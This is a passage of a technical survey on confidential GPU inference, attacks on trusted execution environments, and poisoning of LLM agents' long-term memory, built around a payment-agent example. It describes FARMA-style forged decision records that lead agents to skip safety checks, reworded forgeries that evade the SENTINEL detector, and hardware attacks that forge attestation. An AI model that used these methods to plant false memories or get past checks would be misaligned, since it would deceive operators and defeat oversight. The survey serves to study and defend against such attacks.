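Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two models on the same type of cloud server with and without confidential mode. With it on, Mistral-7B's output fell 15%, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, and Qwen3-30B-A3B's fell 17%, from 994 to 820. (The paper reports losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, calculated relative to the lower speed.) The wait for the first token grew by 22% and 28%, respectively. The larger model also reached its maximum load earlier.

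The cost on Blackwell depends heavily on the software. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured these losses on B200 GPUs:

| Workload | Loss in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| One GPU, tuned software | under 1% |
| Four GPUs, tuned software | about 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, tuned software | about 3% |
| One GPU, unmodified software | 35–39% |
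| Eight GPUs, training a model | 10–13% |

In confidential mode, the GPU computes at its normal speed, and the delay comes from encrypted communication. Sending one command to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands for each step of text generation, a step took 2.41 times as long as it did without confidential mode. Bundling the commands into one reduced this to 1.04 times as long. With several GPUs, the encrypted traffic between them adds a delay that bundling doesn't remove.

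Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in low figures, but they compared runs on one machine and describe the settings behind each result. The H100 and B200 tests used different software and models, so comparing their results doesn't show how much the newer hardware improved. The B200 study leaves out the time needed for attestation and for starting a confidential virtual machine.

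### An hour after launch

Suppose the provider starts the payment agent's server at nine, and at ten the model reads the cached policy page. The company can request a new report at ten, but the launch measurement in it still describes the software the server loaded at nine. The measurement doesn't cover the KV cache, the memory note or the prompt. To conclude that the cache is correct, the company has to assume that the software computed the right numbers from the right text, and that nobody outside the TEE changed them afterwards.

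A bug can make the former assumption false without affecting the measurement. For example, server software that leaves the adapter out of its cache keys would mix up two adapters inside a TEE just as it does outside, and the hardware would still correctly report that this software had started.

The attested software can, however, sign statements about the state it uses. When it starts, it creates a signing key inside the TEE and has the processor include the public key in the attestation report. On each call, it signs a hash of the exact context, the model's identity and the answer. If the log listed the whole policy page but the model had received a shortened one, the signed hash wouldn't match the log. Somebody the company trusts has to read the code to confirm that the software takes the hash after any shortening.

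Such a signature is only as trustworthy as the isolation of the memory behind it. *When Agents Handle Secrets* notes that most of the evidence for the H100's confidential mode still concerns secrecy, with much less on the integrity of tool calls, provenance or freshness.

### Old data that still decrypts

Freshness matters in memory for the same reason as in a log. Suppose the agent's program stores "approve" as a provisional decision, then overwrites it with "hold". An attacker who kept the old encrypted data could put it back, and the processor would decrypt it to "approve". A message authentication code wouldn't catch this, because the attacker would also put back the code that matches the old data.

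To detect old data that has been put back in memory, the processor needs to keep something on the chip that changes with every write. A hash for each piece of memory would take up far too much space there, but a Merkle tree needs only its root on the chip. The processor checks data against this root on every read, and old data fails the check because later writes have changed the root.

The H100 in these tests has 80 GB of memory. If the tree protects it in lines of 64 bytes, a usual unit for processors, then

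80,000,000,000 / 64 = 1,250,000,000 leaves  
2³⁰ < 1,250,000,000 < 2³¹, so the tree has 31 levels.

With 32-byte hashes and no caching, each 64-byte read would require another 992 bytes of hashes. The tree would contain about 2.5 billion hashes and take up 80 GB, as much as the data.

Practical designs use less memory. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) describes how the original SGX gave each 64-byte line a 64-bit version number and used a tree to protect those numbers. The encryption depended on the version number, so writing the same data twice gave different encrypted data. With eight branches at each node, a tree for 80 GB of memory would have 11 levels, and the version numbers alone would take 10 GB. The processor can keep the most-used parts of the tree on the chip, so most reads don't have to go all the way to the root.

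The server writes each entry in a KV cache once and then only reads it, so a cache could work without the tree. If a code on each block covered the request, the layer and the position, as in the VeilKV prototype, no older block could have a valid code for the same place. The GPU would still have to check the codes as fast as it reads the memory.

Data stored on disk has the same problem. If the provider stores the agent's encrypted memory notes and restores last week's copy while the TEE is off, the restarted software will find a valid code on every note. The company can prevent this by keeping its own record of the memory store's latest root.

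### Checking everything at the end

In 1991 Manuel Blum and colleagues described a method that needs no tree, known as offline memory checking. The trusted chip has a clock and two running hashes, one for a list W of everything written and one for a list R of everything read. The hashes don't depend on the order of the entries. Each entry contains an address, a value and the time of writing. The rule is:

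- To write, the chip reads the old entry and adds it to R, then stores the new value with the current time and adds that to W.
- To read, the chip adds the entry to R, then stores the same value again with a new time and adds that to W.
- At the end, the chip reads every address once more and adds the entries to R.

The memory passes if W and R contain the same entries the same number of times and no entry had a timestamp later than the clock's time when the chip read it.

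Here is the provisional decision again. The address is always the same, so the table leaves it out, and the attacker returns the old entry in step 3:

| Step | Added to R | Added to W |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Store "approve" in an empty place | – | (approve, 1) |
| 2. Change it to "hold" | (approve, 1) | (hold, 2) |
| 3. Read it, and get the old entry | (approve, 1) | (approve, 3) |
| Final reading | (approve, 3) | – |

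R now contains (approve, 1) twice, but W contains it only once. The attacker can't fix this mismatch by giving a different answer in the final reading, because the clock has passed 1 and the chip will never write another entry with that time.

The chip needs very little space for this, but it detects the replay only at the end, when the company may already have paid. The harness could hold the payment until after a final read of the memory, which would take about 27 milliseconds for 80 GB at an assumed 3 TB per second. A bigger problem is that every read also causes a write, which would add a lot of memory traffic on a GPU that reads large parts of a model's weights for each token.

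### Why servers gave up the tree

Intel removed the integrity tree when it brought SGX to large servers. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains why. Adding a level to the tree protects eight times as much memory, but the tree then takes up more memory and the processor has to fetch more data for each read. Programs that used a lot of protected memory were already slow, and removing the tree left them with only a small delay from encryption.

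The change raised the amount of memory SGX could encrypt from 512 MB to 1 TB, according to Chuang, Seto and colleagues in *TEE.fail*. It also removed the version numbers. As long as the key stays the same, identical data at the same address now produces the same encrypted data, and old encrypted data remains valid. *SecScale* (2024) describes this as giving up freshness for speed and scale.

Intel added other defences against malicious software on the same machine. For instance, the processor checks at startup that no two protected addresses map to the same memory location, since software could use such a pair to restore old data. Johnson and colleagues at Intel state that the new design does not protect against changes or replays by someone who tampers with the hardware, a weakness that researchers exploited four years later.

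### Attacks on the memory bus

A server's memory modules are separate parts, and data travels to and from them over connections called the memory bus. In 2025, three groups of attacks used a small device on this bus. All require physical access to the server.

In *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*, Underhill (2025) reports that WireTap extracted cryptographic keys from SGX by observing traffic to DDR4, an older type of memory. Battering RAM also targeted DDR4, but its device could interfere with the memory as well as observe it. The device, which cost less than €50 according to KU Leuven, let the researchers read and write SGX-protected memory at will. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), they blamed the lack of freshness checks in Intel's and AMD's designs.

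TEE.fail attacked DDR5, the memory in current servers, with equipment costing under $1,000. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from an Intel machine that attestation listed as fully up to date, and used it to sign reports for software running outside any TEE. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Using both reports, they ran, without any protection, a language model chat program that still passed NVIDIA's check. A provider that did this to the payment company could give the model any context and sign a false record of it.

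In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues published *DDRop*, an attack on freshness. Their device, built from $159 of parts, drops some writes to DDR5 memory, so the processor keeps reading the old data as if it were current. The attack affects TDX, the server version of SGX, and SEV-SNP. On TDX, the researchers gave a virtual machine running software of their choice the launch measurement of a trusted one, and the processor signed a valid report with the false measurement. In TDX's default mode, they could also read another customer's memory and then restore it, leaving the customer's attestation unchanged. SC Media reported in *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* that the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP was more limited.

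Neither Intel nor AMD treats these attacks as faults to repair. Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM fall outside the protection its memory encryption offers and that it wouldn't register them as vulnerabilities. It repeats this position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no countermeasures either, and both companies gave a similar answer to DDRop. A software update couldn't fix the encryption, because it is built into the processor. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix in 2026. When the TEE.fail attack was published, The Hacker News reported no evidence of its use outside research.

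### Attacks without physical access

Intel and AMD do promise to stop malicious software on the host, but in 2026 researchers published several ways around AMD's protection. StackWarp, from the CISPA research centre in Germany, let a malicious host run its own code inside a protected virtual machine. AMD had already released updates for most of the affected processors when the researchers disclosed the flaw in January, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs*.

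Fabricked, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April, gave the host full access to protected memory and let it forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports in *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* that the attack worked every time. AMD issued firmware updates for this attack too.

A client can protect itself from attacks like these by rejecting reports with an old firmware version. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only way to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. An attacker with that secret can sign a report with whatever version number the client requires, so for these processors the reported version is no longer good evidence that the operator installed the updates.

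### Which attacker the claims assume

Asad and Grunseid write that the hardware detects tampering with a virtual machine's memory, including replay. DDRop replays old data on the same kind of hardware without detection. Both can be right, because the claim holds for software attackers and DDRop needs physical access. Intel (2026) separates the two cases for SGX and TDX in a technical paper from April:

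| Protection against | Software attacks | Physical attacks, default mode | Physical attacks, cryptographic integrity mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the memory | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Changing it | Yes | No | Partial |
| Replaying old data | Yes | No | No |

The cryptographic integrity mode adds a short authentication code to each 64-byte line of memory. The code takes up space otherwise used for error correction, so the server can repair fewer accidental bit flips. The mode makes attacks like Battering RAM harder, but an attacker can still replay an old line with its old code, which remains valid. De Meulemeester and colleagues could forge the launch measurement in this mode too.

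Asad and Grunseid also write that the data stays encrypted in the GPU's memory. *CloakLM* (2026) contradicts this for both Hopper, the H100's generation, and Blackwell. The GPU controls which programs can read its main memory, but it doesn't encrypt the contents, because doing so on every access would make the model too slow. The policy page's keys and values are therefore unencrypted there. This memory would be harder for an attacker to tap than a server's ordinary memory modules, because it sits in the same package as the GPU chip.

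These assumptions suit a customer who rents a server from a large cloud company and worries about hackers or other customers. They suit an auditor of the payment agent less well, because a provider that owns its servers can physically access them at will. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention physical access by the operator's staff, tampering during delivery, and access compelled by the authorities.

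One response is to prove who manages the machine. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique number of each processor it manages. The client compares this number with the one in the attestation evidence, which takes about 5 milliseconds. Intel offers a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD has one for cloud companies. Such schemes would stop an attacker who extracted a key from a server at home from passing that server off as a machine in a guarded data centre.

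Sakurai assumes that the organisation signing the certificates keeps its own machines safe, so the scheme can't expose a provider that tampers with its own servers. The payment company would get better evidence if the provider ran the model in a data centre owned by somebody else who has no interest in whether the €48,000 is sent.

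## Is an authentic memory record a true one?

An agent's memory can contain a false note even if the provider keeps the memory inside secure hardware, signs every note and publishes the latest root. If a hijacked plugin had written the payment agent's note about the phone call on 3 March, and nobody had phoned the supplier, every check on the store, the log and the context would still succeed.

The attacker doesn't need a plugin, because an agent that reads a web page or an email may save a false statement from it. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added an attacker's text to a single tool result, then had the agent continue with ordinary tasks over several sessions. With GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026, the text changed the agent's behaviour in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on which of five memory systems the agent used. After another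 model had optimised the text for each system, the range was 30% to 71%.

Four of the five systems stored some version of the text in at least 97% of runs. They differed more in how often a search returned it, from 33% of later tasks with Graphiti to 90% with A-MEM. When the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, the attack failed in every run on one system but worked in 45% of runs on another.

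### What a signature on a note proves

In *SMSR*, Sharma (2026) tested authentication codes on memory entries. The system computes a code over each entry's text, session and time, and ignores entries without a valid code. In 15 office scenarios, such as questions about spending limits, attackers who wrote directly to the database succeeded in 93–100% of trials without the codes and in none with them. When the same false entries came from an authorised user, the attackers succeeded in 93–100% of trials despite the codes. Each of these rates comes from only 15 trials, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

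For authorised users, Sharma adds a vote. The system retrieves the 20 most relevant entries, draws five at random, generates an answer from them, and does this five times. A judging model labels each answer, and the most common label wins. If one of the 20 entries is false, it has a 5/20 = 0.25 chance of being in any one draw. The false answer needs at least three of the five draws, so its chance of winning is at most

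10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ = 0.104.

The measured rate was 8.0% over 450 trials. With three false entries among the 20, the limit rises to 68%. In a smaller store with three false entries among 13, the attackers won 92.7% of the time.

The vote would work poorly for the payment agent. If no other entry repeated a true note about the phone call, that note would also appear in only a quarter of the draws and would usually be outvoted.

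### Forging the agent's own reasoning

Many agents store a record of their past decisions so that they don't have to repeat work. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attack on these records called FARMA. The attacker can write to the memory but can't change the model or its instructions, or watch the model work. The attacker adds false records of a completed safety check, then more records that refer back to them. None of these records contains instructions for the agent. The agent skips the check because its own history seems to show that the check has already been done.

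The team tested three agents with GPT-4o-mini, running 50 trials for each result. The table shows how often the attack succeeded:

| Agent | No defence | A-MemGuard | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Question answering | 52% | 46% | 6% |
| Online shopping | 48% | 38% | 0% |

A-MemGuard, an earlier defence that drops entries which disagree with the majority, did little here because the forgeries had become the majority. On medical records, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B gave the same results as GPT-4o-mini. Karamchandani and colleagues think this agent was the easiest to fool because it had to choose between importing data with or without a check, and had no competing evidence in its context. They suspect that agents which approve financial transactions are similarly vulnerable.

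SENTINEL, the defence they propose, mainly checks wording. Its central component scores each entry on five signs of forgery, such as telltale phrases, a suspiciously perfect record, or a claim of more past runs than the store contains. When the team removed this component, the attack on medical records succeeded every time, and the component alone stopped it. SENTINEL rejected none of 326 genuine entries, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%.

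However, the list of suspicious phrases came from FARMA's own templates, so the test mostly shows that SENTINEL recognises those templates. In a preliminary trial, Karamchandani and colleagues found that SENTINEL gave no significant protection against an attacker who knew the patterns and reworded the notes.

### Rewording the forgery

In August, Rahman and Kim tested reworded forgeries on three models. On all three, the forgeries succeeded about as often against a reproduction of SENTINEL as with no defence. A language model given SENTINEL's warning signs could also write the forgeries by itself, and its first batch included at least one that succeeded against each model tested.

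The two teams also disagree about false alarms. Rahman and Kim found that SENTINEL blocked a third of the cases where an agent could legitimately skip a step, and half in one setup. Their tests included genuine notes worded like a formal audit log, which SENTINEL rejected. A company whose agent keeps formal logs should expect far more false alarms than the results on the 326 genuine entries suggest.

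Rahman and Kim conclude that the threat grows as models improve, because the reworded notes succeeded against the two GPT models in 98–100% of trials and against the smaller Llama model in 44%. Three models are weak evidence for a trend, and in the automated test, all the generated notes worked on GPT-4o-mini but only 77% worked on the more capable GPT-4o. MemoryDojo tested a different kind of attack, but its results show that a newer model is still vulnerable to false memories.

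### Checking what the software did

Rahman and Kim's own defence, Proof-of-Execution Memory (PoEM), ignores the wording of notes. It keeps a separate ledger of the safety steps that the software has carried out, and works like this:

1. When the agent performs a safety step, trusted code in the harness runs it and adds an entry to the ledger. Neither the model nor a plugin can write there.
2. Later, the model proposes to skip the step because its memory says the step is done.
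3. The harness recomputes the ledger's authentication codes and looks for an entry with the same step and the same subject.
4. If it finds one, it allows the skip. If the entry is missing or any code is wrong, it performs the step.

The codes form a chain, like the hash chains in ordinary logs, but with a secret key k that only the trusted code holds:

mᵢ = HMAC(k, action, subject, step number, mᵢ₋₁)

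HMAC is a standard way to build a message authentication code from a hash function. An attacker who gains access to the ledger file can't compute a valid code for an invented entry. Deleting entries wouldn't help either, because the agent would then repeat a step it could have skipped.

In the payment case, the ledger would have no entry for the new-account confirmation described in the forged note, so the harness would require the call before releasing the €48,000.

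PoEM stopped all 300 reworded attacks and all 180 blunt ones on each of the three models. The harness overrides the model's decision, so the models' age matters less here than it does for the attack rates, and these results mainly show that the software follows its rule. PoEM also withstood attackers who knew how it worked and tried to forge a ledger entry, use a genuine entry about another subject, or describe the subject as exempt. A simplified version that checked neither the chain nor the subject failed against the first two.

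Rahman and Kim compared the defences in a separate set of trials. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Defence | Blunt attacks that succeeded | Reworded attacks that succeeded | Legitimate skips preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SENTINEL | 0% | 99% | 67% |
| Anomaly detection | 78% | 85% | 100% |
| Signed entries | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Always perform the step | 0% | 0% | 0% |
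| PoEM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Signing failed for the same reason as in Sharma's tests. The anomaly detector compared the words in each note with those in the agent's ordinary notes. Familiarity scores ranged from 0.111 to 0.286 for genuine notes and from 0.100 to 0.294 for reworded forgeries, so no threshold could separate them. A detector that compared meanings might do better.

Always performing the step is as safe as PoEM and needs no ledger. For a rare payment of €48,000, a company might reasonably make the phone call every time. PoEM is more useful where the step is slow or frequent. Its check took 1.5 milliseconds with 1,000 ledger entries, compared with about 1.2 seconds for a model call. The check took 150 milliseconds with 100,000 entries, because the harness recomputes the whole chain.

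PoEM protects only the decisions that developers have connected to the ledger. If the payment harness checked the ledger before skipping a phone call but not before raising a spending limit, a false note about the limit could still lead it to raise the limit. Entries also never expire. If the ledger recorded only the supplier's name, the harness would accept the March call as grounds for skipping the check after another change of account in June, so the entry's subject should include the account number. The tests covered medical records, question answering and purchases, and two of these scenarios also ran on LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents.

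### Steps and facts

A ledger entry can show that the harness placed a call and that it lasted two minutes, but not who answered. If the telephone number came from a fraudulent invoice, the fraudster may have confirmed his own bank account, and PoEM would then accept the entry as grounds for skipping the next check. If an employee made the call instead of the harness, the trusted code could record only that the employee had clicked a button to confirm it.

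A signed record of a tool call also doesn't show that the tool's output was true. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) has the harness sign a receipt for every call, with hashes of the input and output, and compares the model's statements with the receipts. On 1,800 constructed responses, this method caught 91% of the invented or misreported results. Of the responses it rated as fully verified, 98.7% were correct. Most of the remaining 1.3% had a valid receipt for a tool that had returned wrong data.

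The system in *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) links each claim in an answer to the run that produced it and to a source passage. It reports separately whether the record is intact and whether the passage supports the claim. It rejected all 144 records the team had tampered with. But it accepted all 16 unsupported claims the team had worded to resemble the source, because its simplest test of support checks only whether at least half of the claim's words appear in the passage.

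That test would accept a policy page that requires a phone call as support for the claim that no phone call is needed, because nearly all the words are the same. A stricter test that also checks for conflicts between claim and passage still accepted 7% of unsupported claims in a larger trial.

### Who vouches for an outside fact

If the software can't verify an outside claim, it can at least keep track of where the claim came from. This is difficult when the model rewrites what it reads. For example, an agent might restate a fraudulent email in its own words in a note, and the harness would then sign the note as the agent's work.

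*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) adds to a signed Merkle log an estimate of how strongly each earlier entry influenced each new note. If a chain of strong influence leads from a note back to an untrusted source, the agent can still use the note to answer questions, but the harness refuses sensitive actions based on it. In a banking test with a deliberately vulnerable setup, attacks succeeded in all six cases with signatures alone and in none with MemLineage. In the ordinary setup, only one of the six succeeded without any defence.

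The estimates get weaker as the model rewrites its notes. In one simulation, link strength started at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each further rewriting, reaching 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22 at the fifth link. A threshold of 0.3 would detect the first rewriting but not the fifth.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) avoids these estimates. The harness labels each piece of text by the channel it arrived through, and anything the model derives from untrusted text keeps the untrusted label, however harmless it looks. An untrusted value can determine an action only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that exact action, including the tool, the value and the amount. Each approval works only once.

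In Louck's tests on eight models, no attack got past this rule. Attacks using rewritten or falsely corroborated notes succeeded against three other kinds of defence, including one modelled on MemLineage, up to 68% of the time.

The payment company could use its supplier register and the supplier's bank as the two sources. But if a clerk had updated the register from the fraudulent email, the register wouldn't be an independent source, and software would have trouble detecting the problem. Louck's guarantee also depends on correct labels, so a trusted channel that an attacker has taken over remains a risk. The rule covers only actions, so an untrusted note can still influence what the agent tells its user.

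### Notes that become false

A note can be true when the agent writes it and false by the time the agent reads it. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accept Changes, Reject Attacks* that an agent has to update its memory for real changes and reject planted ones. An email announcing a new bank account could be either, and the honest and fraudulent versions might use the same words.

Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to manage an agent's memory. They counted an answer only if it was correct and was based on complete, current and unpoisoned records. Training more than doubled the overall score, but the model still made mistakes, and the main test of planted information had only 47 questions.

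Security software can write misleading notes too. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) examines a defence that learns rules from the attacks it observes. After a real attack, the defence stored a rule that blocked the attack but caused a lasting loss of service. It wrote the rule through its normal learning process, without the attacker ever touching its memory.

Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, argues in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) that companies often treat a memory as accurate because it is permanent. Habler recommends recording where each memory came from, requiring explicit authorisation and setting expiry dates. An expiry date on the March note would eventually force a new phone call, but it wouldn't protect the first payment.

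### Looking for an attack afterwards

An investigator who suspects a false memory can check the order of the agent's actions. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) studied attacks in which a planted memory makes an agent send information to the attacker. When the agent had to fetch the planted text with a logged tool call, it read from memory before sending the information in all 289 successful attacks in the main comparison.

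Agents also read their memory before sending something in 25% to 58% of harmless runs, depending on the model. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sessions are attacks and the detector flags all of them. Even at the lowest rate, it would also flag about 2,400 harmless sessions, so fewer than 4% of its alarms would be real. Checking the recipient didn't solve the problem, because a rule against unfamiliar addresses flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside recipients. An earlier version of the paper recommended the pattern as a first filter, but Leong has withdrawn that advice.

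The pattern can still narrow an investigation. If the payment agent could reach its memory only through logged calls, the log would show which notes it had read before it approved the invoice. Many harnesses instead insert memories into the context automatically. A log of the agent's tool calls doesn't show these insertions, so the harness would have to log each one separately.

Finding the false note may not be enough to remove its effects. Yang and colleagues found that agents copied planted text into new notes, or into older harmless ones, in all five memory systems. With A-MEM, about 40% of the later sessions that retrieved planted material retrieved at least one such copy, and this rose to 63% with the optimised text. The company could restore a snapshot of the memory from before the attack, but would lose every true note the agent had written since.

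## How far do machine-checked proofs reach when the system contains a neural network?

Proof-of-Execution Memory and Louck's approval rule both protect the payment agent by having ordinary software overrule the model. That software is small and follows fixed rules, so its developers can prove properties of it that nobody can prove of the network.

### What a proof about a program establishes

Suppose the harness labels every stored note as trusted or untrusted, and can do only three things to its memory:

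- save a tool's output as an untrusted note;
- save text that the user typed as a trusted note;
- add a trusted copy of an untrusted note, with an entry in a confirmation log, when the user confirms it.

The developers want to prove that every trusted note either came from the user's keyboard or has an entry in the log. An empty memory satisfies this because it contains no trusted notes. Saving a tool's output adds no trusted note, saving typed text adds one that the user typed, and confirming a note adds one together with its log entry. By induction, the claim holds after any number of these operations in any order, whereas a tester could try a million sequences and miss one that fails.

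Proofs about real software are long, and people make mistakes in them. A proof assistant such as Lean checks each step with a small core program called the kernel. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the definitions the developers wrote.

Those definitions describe a mathematical model of the code. If the company's actual harness also has an import script that copies notes from an old database and marks them as trusted, the theorem still holds for the mathematical model, but the harness breaks the rule.

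For the payment agent, a company might want proof of three different statements:

- **The memory code obeys its rules.** For example, an account number from an email can't reach the payment tool unless somebody has confirmed it.
- **The provider ran the network correctly on this state.** The answer "approve" is what the agreed model computes from the logged context.
- **The network uses this state as intended.** It approves the payment if the context justifies doing so, and otherwise holds it.

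Developers can prove the statement about the memory code. An auditor can check the provider's computation by repeating it or by verifying a cryptographic proof of it. Song's Lean theorems for FlashProve-Next cover part of the mathematics behind one such proof. Nobody can currently prove that a large model uses its context as intended.

### PerMIT's trust assumption and seven operations

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proves two theorems about an agent's memory. It assumes that content is trustworthy only if the user typed it or if it is an exact value that somebody confirmed at a checkpoint called the gate. Everything else is untrusted, including web pages, files, tool outputs and text the user pasted.

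The design uses two models. The protected model plans the work and calls the tools, but it can't read untrusted content. A second model, the quarantined reader, searches the untrusted memory but has no tools. When the reader finds something, the protected model receives only a handle, a label such as h₃ that stands for the text without revealing it. The protected model has seven memory operations:

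| Operation | Effect | What the protected model gets back |
|---|---|---|
| write | Stores a note the model composed | An acknowledgement |
| recall | Looks up a stored item | The text if it is trusted, otherwise a handle |
| fill | Starts a search of untrusted memory by the reader | A handle, even if the search finds nothing |
| crystallize | Stores a summary by the reader, which stays untrusted | A handle |
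| display | Shows content to the user | An acknowledgement |
| confirm | Asks for approval of an exact text, for one named tool or for the model to read | "Accept" or "reject"; after an acceptance, a readable copy exists |
| evict | Deletes an item | An acknowledgement |

The theorem called Action Integrity concerns sensitive tools, such as the one that sends payments. In simplified notation, every call to a sensitive tool t with an argument v satisfies

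Typed(v) or Confirmed(v, t).

In words, by the time of the call, the user had either typed this exact value or confirmed it for this exact tool. Like the proof above, this one is by induction over every operation the interface allows.

The other theorem, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂. They start with the same trusted memory and history, and have the same typed inputs, timing of events and random choices. Their untrusted memories can differ in any way. The theorem states that

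DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⇒ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂).

DT is the display transcript, which records everything the gate showed and every decision made there. Beh is the protected model's behaviour, meaning its operations, tool calls and replies. If the memory holds a thousand malicious notes in one run and none in another, but the gate shows the same things and receives the same decisions, the model behaves identically in both runs.

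The proof compares the two runs step by step. If the model has received the same information in both, it chooses the same next operation. The reply is then a fixed word, a handle, a decision from the transcript or text from trusted memory, so it is also the same. Handle numbers depend only on the operations the model has carried out, and an empty search returns a handle like any other, so nothing the model receives depends on whether the untrusted memory contains anything.

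Both proofs represent the neural network as an arbitrary function that picks the next operation, so the theorems would hold even if a random number generator made the choices. They therefore apply to models of any size, but they provide no evidence that a model's choices are good.

### A forged note reaches the gate

Jiang and colleagues trace an attack that hides in a web page about a dentist. The forged note about the phone call would go through the same interface like this:

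| Step | Event | What the protected model receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent opens a web page that contains "New account confirmed by phone on 3 March". The harness stores the page as untrusted. | An acknowledgement |
| 2 | The model asks for a summary of supplier notes. The reader includes the sentence, and the summary stays untrusted. | Handle h₂ |
| 3 | In a later session, a clerk types "Pay the invoice if someone has confirmed the new account". | The typed request |
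| 4 | The model starts a search for the confirmation. | Handle h₃ |
| 5 | The model asks to read h₃. The gate shows the exact sentence, its untrusted origin and the clerk's request. | "Reject", or "accept" and a readable copy |

Before step 5, the forged sentence cannot influence the model. At step 5, a person or another model has to decide whether to believe it. A careful clerk would ask who made the call, but a hurried one might accept a sentence that looks like an ordinary business note. A model operating the gate would have the same sentence and label, and probably couldn't phone the supplier. The theorems limit the attack to this one logged decision, and the remaining risk is that the person or model decides badly.

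The account number needs its own confirmation if it came from a tool. But if the clerk reads the number on a fraudulent invoice and types it in, it counts as trusted and needs no confirmation. In PerMIT, trust refers to where a value came from and who authorised it, and Jiang and colleagues state that it doesn't mean the value is correct.

A confirmation also remains valid after the first payment. It is tied to one value and one tool, but not to an amount, purpose or date, so the account number that the clerk confirmed in March could receive a different payment in June without another confirmation. Louck's rule is stricter because it requires a new approval for each action. PerMIT is stricter about reading because an untrusted note can't influence even an ordinary answer until somebody confirms it.

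Jiang and colleagues tested the design on Trojan Hippo, a set of attacks that plant a dormant instruction in one session and trigger it in another. No attack succeeded when a language model operated the gate, whether it was the agent's own model or a small Qwen model. But even when the gate accepted everything, only 0% to 10% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the agent's model. The tests therefore provide limited evidence about how well the models judged their inputs. Nobody has yet tried to optimise an attack against a live gate.

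The models at the gate also rejected useful content. With Kimi-K2.5 as the agent, the main usefulness score was 90 out of 100 when every decision at the gate was correct, 89 when Kimi checked its own requests, and 50 when the larger of the two Qwen models checked them.

An extension of PerMIT lets users share confirmed notes. A note that has N confirmations for a tool becomes available to everyone without further checks. If an attacker controls f of the confirming accounts and each honest reviewer detects a false note with probability q, the chance that all the others miss it is at most

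(1 − q)^(N−f).

With N = 10, f = 3 and q = 0.7, the chance that all seven honest reviewers miss the note is 0.3⁷, or about one in 4,600. (The full formula adds a term for notes that somebody disputes.) The calculation assumes that each reviewer has a 0.7 chance of detecting the note even when the earlier ones have missed it. If all seven use the same model and make the same mistake, the chance is 0.3. Jiang and colleagues found in simulations that correlated errors raised the risk, and they recommend drawing reviewers from different models and users.

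### What Lean checked in PerMIT

Lean checked both theorems, which cover a single user, runs of any length, and any choices by the model and the attacker. The proofs of the top-level theorems depend on two of Lean's standard axioms and have no skipped steps.

Writing the Lean proofs also exposed mistakes in the design. In an earlier version, confirming a note could have relabelled the original as trusted. The note's identifier depended on how many untrusted items the attacker had added, so this would have leaked information about untrusted memory to the protected model. PerMIT now makes a copy with an independent identifier. The team also found that a message acknowledging pasted text must not go to the protected model, because it would reveal that someone had pasted text.

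Several parts have only proofs on paper:

- the connection between confirming many values at once and the rest of the system (Lean checked the batch step separately);
- confirmations that stay valid after the harness cancels the call they belonged to;
- comparisons that start partway through arbitrary runs;
- the step from users who react to what they see to the fixed sequences of decisions in the Lean model;
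- everything about shared memory, including the formula above.

Jiang and colleagues warn that the kernel certifies only the formal statements, not that a deployed harness matches the model or that whoever operates the gate is reliable. The theorems also don't cover timing or compromised parts of the harness. A company that installed PerMIT would need to check that no other program writes to its memory store and that the gate displays exactly what it passes on. Jiang and colleagues will share the Lean files on request and plan to release them when the paper is published.

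### Complete logging as an assumption

A proof about logs must similarly assume that the log is complete, because a program that examines a log can't find an action that never entered it. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) states this assumption and includes it in its security bound. Despite its name, the system in that paper is unrelated to Rahman and Kim's ledger.

Their design separates the agent's planner from three other components. A gateway allows or denies each action, an effector carries it out, and a recorder signs the log. A validator then checks that every logged action had permission and that nobody has altered the record. Rhodes and Kang assume that for every lasting change or outside effect m, the log contains an event e with

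Seal(e) < Commit(m).

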